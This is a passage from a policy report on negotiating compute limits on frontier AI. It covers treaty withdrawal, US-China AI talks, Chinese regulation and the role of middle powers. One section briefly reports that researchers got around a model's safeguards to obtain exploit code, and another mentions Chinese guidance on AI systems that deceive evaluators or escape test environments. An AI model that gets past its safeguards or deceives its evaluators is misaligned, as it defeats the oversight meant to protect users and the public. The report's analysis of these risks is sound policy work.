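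**A guaranteed tie** is aimed at China. The leader would stop at an agreed ceiling and let the follower reach it, and both would then be held there. This addresses Goldstein and Salib's point about permanent second place and doesn't rely on an American promise not to misuse a decisive advantage. Delaney doubts that any such promise could bind Washington once it had the advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer work.

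The tie would require the United States to give up its lead, which officials who already consider every lead too small may not accept. They would be more likely to accept it if they thought that China was about to catch up anyway, or that both countries faced a serious risk of disaster. A tie would do little to attract Russia, which is too far behind to reach the ceiling soon. Continuing to deny chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea is more realistic than making them any of these offers.

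### Leaving openly

A state can also end its obligations without breaking them. Finke recommends that an agreement capping training compute last five years, during which a new international body would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

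Finke bases the notice period on the risk that an outsider gets enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice is long enough for other states to cut off rented compute and stop chip deliveries, but too short for equipment controls to have much effect. A departing state could also use the time to assemble chips and prepare its training run. If penalties applied only to breaches, any state could avoid them by giving notice, so the members would have to decide in advance which benefits a state would lose by leaving. If leaving meant losing too much, governments unsure how their view of AI might change would be less willing to join.

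If the agreement has a fixed end date, Finke expects developers who think it will lapse to prepare for its end. Governments would also be more tempted to cheat as the date approached, because they would have less future cooperation to lose.

States have often left arms agreements openly. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some members still dispute its validity.

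New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, weakened in stages. It had a ten-year term, allowed one extension of up to five years and let either party withdraw on three months' notice. The parties extended it by the full five years. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation instead of withdrawing, and accused the United States of failing to comply. Russia said it would still respect the caps, but it stopped the inspections and data exchanges that let the United States check. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

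Russia escaped the treaty's checks, and both parties later became free of its caps, without needing a secret arsenal. In between, the caps remained for nearly three years without the means to verify them. A similar gap would be much more dangerous under a strict AI limit, because nuclear forces usually take months or years to expand, while a large AI cluster could pass the draft treaty's training cap within hours.

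## What China's government has said and done

China is the only state besides the United States that could build frontier AI within the next few years, so no shared limit would hold for long without it. By early December 2026, the Chinese government had agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi Jinping had called several times for AI to stay under human control. But China had not promised to limit AI development, and President Trump had said he would not slow down.

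### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the discussion moved to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

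The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the Chinese attendees as the foreign ministry, four science, economic and internet agencies, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It lists no military or intelligence body, although one of those would be likely to run any covert programme.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI safety then largely lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to put on while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the narrower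 aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

The written record is clearest for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) give almost the same account. In both, the two governments agree to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government defines an incident or commits to reporting one within a set time in the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress had recommended such a channel but noted that earlier hotlines between the two countries had a mixed history.

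Trump gave two incompatible accounts of what China wanted. Before the summit, he said he would leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi's remarks fit neither account very well. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other.

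Bessent said on 10 November he expected the new dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and accounts of the meeting differ on an important point. In the Chinese version, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans would always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI would not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

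The evidence for the stronger promise is therefore an American official's television interview. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the summit.

| Meeting | What both sides reported | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first discussion of AI risks | US: concern about misuse, including by China. China: objections to chip controls |
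| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for further talks on AI | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | US: the leaders would call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control over AI in some form | US: humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes |

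### Human control is not a limit on development

A promise of human control restricts how people use and supervise an AI system but doesn't limit how capable the system may be. If China or the United States trained a military model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that country would still be keeping the promise Bessent described as long as it required an officer to approve every attack the model planned.

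The two kinds of promise would coincide only if a government concluded that it could not control a more capable system and therefore should not build one. Amodei and other supporters of pacing reason this way. Xi has warned of risks that arise from within AI as well as from its misuse, which is close to saying that such a system could not be controlled, but he has not said in public that it therefore should not be built. In Washington he spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". His foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the purpose of the new dialogue as preventing misuse and abuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

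Like other limits on use, human control is harder to verify than a training cap. Inspectors can't tell from a data centre whether an officer will read a targeting recommendation before approving it.

### How Beijing answered the pacing proposals

China's government has criticised the American case for pacing without saying whether it would accept pacing itself. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing and had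 taken no position on any particular mechanism.

The criticism has a factual basis, since Amodei paired pacing with continued chip controls and with measures against distillation and model theft. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published one of his own. He warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Chen's ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency, so he has reason both to fear American models and to want equally good ones.

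The nearest thing to an opening came from the state broadcaster, China Central Television, around the start of September. Its post set out two conditions for talks with the United States:

- The two sides should distinguish a genuine security threat from ordinary technological competition.
- Washington should first show that any rules bind its own companies equally, and let third parties audit those companies.

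The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress says many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, and argues that Washington has already met much of the second condition. For example, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But a broadcaster's post does not commit the government to anything, and this one included lengthy complaints about Anthropic.

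A limit negotiated by only two countries would also fit poorly with China's stated preference for global rules. China wants those rules to be based on broad consensus, with the United Nations playing the central role. In July it launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States has not endorsed the UN as the main forum, so disagreement over where to negotiate could delay an agreement even if both governments wanted one.

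### What Chinese law requires

China's main binding rules on models such as chatbots are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some providers must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, so the measures cover development to some extent, but they do not limit compute or ability.

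The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, deals more directly with the dangers that worry supporters of pacing. It names AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. But it is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

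| | Interim Measures | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Guidance |
| Who follows it | Providers of generative AI to the public | Developers who choose to |
| Outside evaluator's right to monitor training | None | None |
| Cap on compute or ability | None | None |
| Military and closed state laboratories | Exempt if they offer no public service | No duty to follow it |

The exemption in the last row comes from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A state laboratory that opened a chatbot to the public would have to comply, but a military laboratory or one that served only ministries would not. Applying a shared limit to the exempt laboratories would require a new law or an order from the leadership.

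The rules also leave a gap in the civilian sector, because publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions could prevent foreign access to a dangerous model, but its developer could still build a successor.

Beijing could quickly impose a limit on its companies. Developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and they remember how the authorities punished the ride-hailing company DiDi and the payments company Ant Group for displeasing them. Xi Jinping could also bind the armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which he chairs. Foreign governments would have trouble confirming that he had done so.

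### Military AI and the search for a state project

Public evidence about China's military AI mostly concerns applications. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of 343 AI contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2020 for work such as drones, intelligence analysis and predicting equipment failures. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, far less than the $12 billion to $25 billion that an American laboratory spent on frontier research compute alone in 2026. However, the estimate is old and relies on public procurement records, which leave out the most secret work.

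The PLA can also use models that others have built. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, for gathering and processing intelligence. Chan told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. That shows demand for good models, but it is not evidence that the agencies are training frontier models themselves.

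No public evidence shows that China has a secret frontier programme. Its best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The closest thing to a national crash programme is in chips, where Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build almost every part of the supply chain in China. Huawei coordinates a network of factories, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that only ASML now sells, though commercial use is probably years away. If the effort succeeds, China will depend less on foreign suppliers who could enforce a limit.

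The state might instead take over a company's model. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gave four writers' informal guesses about what Beijing would do with the first Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. They put the odds that the government would keep it inside ministries and laboratories at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Three of the four thought a gradual release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was at least as likely as any alternative. These guesses are about access to a model, so they don't directly measure the chance of a covert programme.

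The writer who gave 45% based it partly on history. China kept its early nuclear and satellite programmes highly classified, and under Mao it built whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the United States and the Soviet Union. She argues that a model would be easier to hide than a factory, because satellites can't show which chips are in a data centre or how heavily they are used. Finding staff would be harder, since China's leading AI researchers form a small circle and many have worked abroad. She therefore expects the state to absorb part of an existing company before it tries to build a secret laboratory from scratch.

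One of her colleagues thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce the necessary breakthroughs by itself. China Books Review's *Before parity* considers China more likely than the United States to nationalise its laboratories, but agrees that this would destroy the market conditions behind the laboratories' progress. A secret project would probably have to give up some speed for control, at least until AI could do most of the research.

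### The case that China would accept a limit

A country in second place can gain more from a tie than the leader can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and China has a 30% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 30 to China and 70 to the United States. Before counting the danger of the race itself, a tie that gave each country 50 would leave China better off and the United States worse off. Trump's complaint that the Chinese want to stop American progress fits this logic.

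Fear of losing control of AI would also give China's government a reason to keep to shared limits. The Center for American Progress infers this fear from the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July gives the inference some support, since he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI's risks. A vice minister of China's planning agency said similar things in June, and Framework 3.0 shows that Chinese technical bodies have thought about specific ways people could lose control of AI.

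Several Chinese policy figures also favour cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

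China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, argues that a rule on frontier AI would be practical. By his count, perhaps two dozen organisations in China and the United States hold the frontier compute, chips and models, while American tariffs covered some 50,000 exporters. He notes that by mid-2025 China had issued as many new national AI safety standards that year as in 2022 to 2024 combined. He wants rules in place before open-weight models and foreign sales spread the technology beyond either government's control.

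Most of this evidence shows support for talks and domestic safety work, and much less of it shows support for a cap. The former officials and academics do not speak for the government. The small number of companies that Andrade describes would make a limit easier to enforce, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing wants one.

### The case that China would refuse

People who have negotiated with Beijing tend to be more doubtful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser during the Geneva talks, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Global Times reacted to Amodei's essay with much the same suspicion. In September, Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) went further. They claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected more restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

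*Before parity* argues from the history of nuclear arms control that serious negotiations will have to wait until China has comparable abilities. Goldstein and Salib's argument that China won't accept permanent second place leads to a similar conclusion. The disagreement between the two readings therefore depends partly on whether the limit would leave China level with the United States or preserve an American lead.

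Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI that is useful across manufacturing, health care, research and public services, rather than artificial general intelligence. He points to the government's "AI Plus" programme and to robotics, a main target of a new $138 billion national investment fund. Some Chinese companies do talk about building general intelligence. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

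A focus on deployment could make a limit either harder or easier to agree on. A government with that focus may see little danger in frontier models and little reason to accept inspectors, but it would also lose less from a cap on new training than one that expected general intelligence to decide the contest. The draft treaty would let China keep putting existing models into factories and hospitals. Its chip restrictions would bother Beijing more, because widespread deployment takes a lot of computing power.

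Chinese attitudes to the danger of runaway AI seem to have changed since the Geneva talks. In 2024 officials dismissed it as theoretical, but by September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator was warning about frontier models escaping from test environments. China's objections to American chip controls have not softened. It would therefore be more likely to accept a limit that visibly applied to American companies and let China reach the same ceiling than one presented as protecting the American lead. It is hard to judge how likely, because the Trump administration has refused to slow down and so has not made Beijing choose.

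### The 2015 accord on commercial spying

China has made one promise to the United States that resembles a limit on secret computer work. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline, much as Trump and Xi did for AI in 2026. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage or provide for inspectors.

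In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that active intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the accord.

FireEye gave several possible reasons for the earlier decline. Security researchers had publicly identified a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and the United States had charged five of its officers in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private gain. Shortly before Xi's 2015 visit, Washington signalled that it was preparing sanctions. The accord may have reinforced the decline but can't have started it.

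FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent fall may reflect better concealment. Much of the hacking moved from military units to hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security, who were generally more careful. CrowdStrike, another security company, saw attempts against seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the signing, the first a day after.

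By 2018 the US government had concluded that China had resumed stealing commercial secrets or had never entirely stopped. The US Trade Representative found in March that Beijing was still conducting and supporting such theft. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord. The Justice Department then charged two men with breaking into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in a campaign it linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

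This record is fairly discouraging, though the agreement it tests was weak. Chinese hackers seem to have responded to exposure, criminal charges and the threat of sanctions, which is some evidence that a larger penalty (L in the compliance condition) can change Beijing's behaviour. The effect faded as the trade dispute grew and China had less goodwill to protect. The formal American finding also came two and a half years after the signing. That is longer than the 2.3 years a hidden AI project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need in one of the faster cases worked out earlier, in which methods double in efficiency each year.

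The accord's wording also caused trouble, because it prohibited theft only for commercial purposes. A spy who steals the weights of an American model could claim to be studying a military threat, even if a Chinese company later benefits. A cap on training compute doesn't depend on intent, because a run above the threshold breaks the limit whether its purpose is to sell software or to plan a war.

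## Governments other than the United States and China

A limit that bound only the United States and China would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest is in middle powers, states that are less powerful than those two but have enough money, industry or influence to matter in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on which states qualify.

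Few middle powers could reach the frontier alone, so most would give up little by accepting a limit. But they fear depending on models that a foreign government can switch off, which gives them a reason to build their own.

In the worked example of the compliance condition, an undetected lead was worth 60 to a state, mutual restraint was worth 10, and the programme cost 5. A middle power with only a one-in-five chance of gaining that lead could expect 12 from trying, or 7 after costs, so it would do better to keep the limit even if nobody could detect a breach. If it also valued having a powerful model under its own control at 10, an undetected breach would be worth 17, but an 11% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. It might also get much of that control legally, by building the best model the limit allowed.

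### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

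The order was an export control. Anthropic needed a licence before it could transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, made much the same argument in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

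On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign organisations could use Mythos.

Other governments had almost no influence over this. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption and heard there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Telegraph got that account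 from one unnamed source close to Trump.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that it is "never a good idea to have one option", quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French company Mistral, according to Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

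The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, that week. The six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

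When the United States' G7 partners were most alarmed about frontier AI, they mainly asked Washington for access to it. G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Their joint statement asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

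The order may not have been aimed at allies. Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that it was a perhaps mistaken response to a security problem, not a deliberate "kill switch" against them. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) says it is plausible that Washington wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls to do it. It adds that Europe lost little in the short run because other models could do most of the same work.

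But allies learned that they could lose a model overnight, whatever the motive. This weakens the offer of reliable access to the best permitted models as a reason to join a limit. A government that gave up its own programme in exchange for access would now want something stronger than a promise, such as the right to withhold chips or chipmaking machines if that access ended.

Access remained uneven after July. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, but it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

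### What other governments are building

The EU's largest project is a set of large AI computing centres called "gigafactories". European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion a gigawatt, that would buy about 800 megawatts, or just over 110 megawatts a site. The largest American sites have many times that power. AI Frontiers had already criticised the EU in June for scaling down its plans and for repeated delays to a law meant to speed up construction.

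Mistral is Europe's only large developer of AI models. In late October it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. Anyone can download the model, so no foreign government can cut France off from it, but it does not put France at the frontier. In June Mistral was discussing a valuation of €20 billion with investors, roughly what Anthropic spends on research computing in two years.

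Britain has no frontier model of its own. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for domestic developers could buy about 15,000 H100s and the data centre to run them, if all of it were spent on hardware. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100.

Britain's attitude to a limit may therefore depend on how strict the limit is. At 40% of peak speed, Isambard-AI would take about a year and a half to do a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level would barely restrict what Britain can do now. But the machine would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 in about five days. A limit that low would stop national programmes as well as the frontier companies.

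The next table covers other governments. Its figures come from announcements between 2024 and early 2026, and several are for planned machines rather than working ones.

| Government | Main aim | Money or computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Access in exchange for hosting, plus local models | A planned 5-gigawatt campus, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners | K2 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, built on a Chinese one |
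| Saudi Arabia | Access in exchange for hosting, plus an Arabic model | 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 through the state-owned company Humain | ALLaM, an Arabic-language model |
| Japan | Local models and domestic chips | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Japanese-language models and prototype transistors from the chipmaker Rapidus |
| South Korea | Local models close to the frontier | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for the government and four companies | Several open models, one with 519 billion parameters |
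| India | Models for Indian languages | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) and some 38,000 shared chips | A model with 105 billion parameters from the company Sarvam |
| Russia | A model independent of the West | Mainly through state-controlled Sberbank, with no comparable public total | GigaChat Ultra, with about 700 billion parameters |
| Israel | Access and applied research | A national supercomputer costing about $140 million | Open models from a private company, AI21 Labs |

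South Korea comes closest to aiming for the frontier, because its government asked the teams it selected to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The country's chips could together finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 11 days, even if each were only as fast as an H100, but they are for five buyers. The Gulf states could eventually have more computing power than South Korea, though American companies will use much of it.

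These governments have said much less about limits than about building AI. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe unless reduced, but they did not promise to stop at any threshold. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, while Russia and China did not. Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, partly because it thought the text neglected national security.

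Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties. The Commission can change this threshold without a new vote on the whole law, so Europe has some of the legal powers it would need for a cap, but the duties don't stop anyone from training a larger model. At Evian, Macron wanted democracies to regulate frontier AI together and keep it from authoritarian governments, an arrangement that would leave out China.

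### Whether suppliers could press the two leaders

Middle powers could agree on a limit among themselves and then try to get the United States and China to accept it. A few of them could apply pressure because they control supplies that nobody can yet replace, notably Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory. But middle powers also depend on American models, cloud companies and, in many cases, military protection, which limits what they can threaten.

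Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe one way to use that control. The United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each give their manufacturers a quota for high-performance AI chips, coordinated through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. A factory would need a licence to exceed a set output, and could lose its licence or its supply of equipment if it broke the rules. The scheme draws on both OPEC, the group of oil producers, and American production quotas for controlled drugs.

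The United States is one of the five producers in this plan, so the plan does not show what the other four could achieve against American wishes. Carney's proposal comes closer to showing this. He wants Canada, Britain and other European countries to join with South Korea and Japan, share computing power and use their firms in the AI supply chain for leverage. Chatham House similarly suggests that a middle power could gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the chain.

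A supplier pact would not need many members, because the loss of any one essential component can stop production. Its main purpose would be to spread the harm from retaliation among its members. If the Netherlands alone withheld lithography machines, Washington could direct all its pressure at one small country. American export controls could also badly hurt ASML, which makes the machines, because its subsidiary Cymer makes laser equipment for them in the United States.

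An embargo would also work slowly, because the leaders would keep the factories and chips they already have. The computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under two days. Suppliers could slow the growth of the largest training runs, but they could not enforce a cap near today's level by themselves. Withholding South Korean memory would probably take effect fastest, since Nvidia needs constant deliveries.

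What middle powers would ask for is a harder problem. In an essay, the research group Forethought advises them not to try to build frontier models and suggests they trade chips for guaranteed access to American ones. It says they could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and being ready to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States refused. Forethought concedes that this last step is far outside what governments would now consider.

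If middle powers traded their leverage for access, they would be helping the United States to race. Under the essay's basic bargain, they help Washington beat China and receive a share of the benefits. The essay also suggests demanding a slowdown if American dominance seems near, but by its account Washington might refuse, since a leader that sees little danger in continuing would have much to lose by pausing. By then the suppliers might also have less to bargain with. Threatening to supply China would be especially awkward for a coalition that wanted a limit, because carrying out the threat would help the other leading country advance.

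Middle powers probably have a better chance of supporting a limit that the United States and China already want. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable states that both find credible can mediate and certify. Britain has the testing expertise, and China might accept a third country's inspectors more easily than American ones. But a certifier can do little without guaranteed access, and Britain was reportedly excluded from the Mythos 5.1 tests. China also may not regard a close American ally as neutral.

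The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, shows the risk of relying on voluntary coordination. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that it has no inspectors, decides by consensus and does not include China. Russia, a member, has used the consensus rule to block new controls since invading Ukraine in 2022. An alliance of chip suppliers would need a way to act over a member's objection.

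### States that stay outside

A state outside a limit could take in chips, researchers or companies leaving a member country. To prevent this, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own or operate the AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence. Each party would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions, restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks.

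Chips are the most immediate concern. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to Humain and the Emirati company G42. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so either company could use its share to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The host country would still have those chips if it then refused to join a limit.

Members would therefore need some control over chips before shipping them. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss offline licensing, which lets a chip perform only a fixed amount of computing before its owner has to get a new licence, and which works without an internet connection. The licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip moved to a state outside the agreement. Manufacturers might be able to add a basic version to existing chips within a year through a software update, but a well-resourced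 government could tamper with it. A more secure version would need several years of research.

**Researchers** can move abroad more easily than chips can, and many already have somewhere to go. AI Frontiers describes foreign nationals in American laboratories as crucial to model development, and the June order briefly barred those at Anthropic from using the company's newest models. Restricting foreigners could push some of the most capable researchers towards a state outside the limit. A better precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up in Moscow after the Soviet collapse to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. A similar scheme for AI researchers would cost little compared with a large data centre.

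Companies have moved to escape political trouble before. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it. In January 2026 the Chinese government began reviewing whether the deal complied with its export rules, so Manus was still subject to Chinese scrutiny after the move.

The United States could also act against a company that tries to leave. The June order required a licence to transfer the Anthropic models to any foreign person. It alarmed America's allies, but a similar order could help enforce a limit by stopping a company from taking its weights abroad. According to The Next Web, export specialists doubted that the law covers foreigners who only use a model over the internet, but sending the weights to another country is much closer to an ordinary export.

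A company that did leave would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity, and customers or a government to pay for them. The Gulf states are the most plausible hosts, though they depend on the United States for security as well as chips. Russia would have fewer political reasons to refuse but could offer much less hardware. Distributed training could make smaller hosts more useful, since Google DeepMind has trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them.

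India and Israel show that a friendly state can stay outside a major arms treaty for decades. Neither has ever joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India is known to have nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their rules so that it could buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. A large, friendly country outside an AI limit might expect similar treatment, particularly if the United States wanted its support against China.

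## The NSA and other agencies inside a state that has agreed

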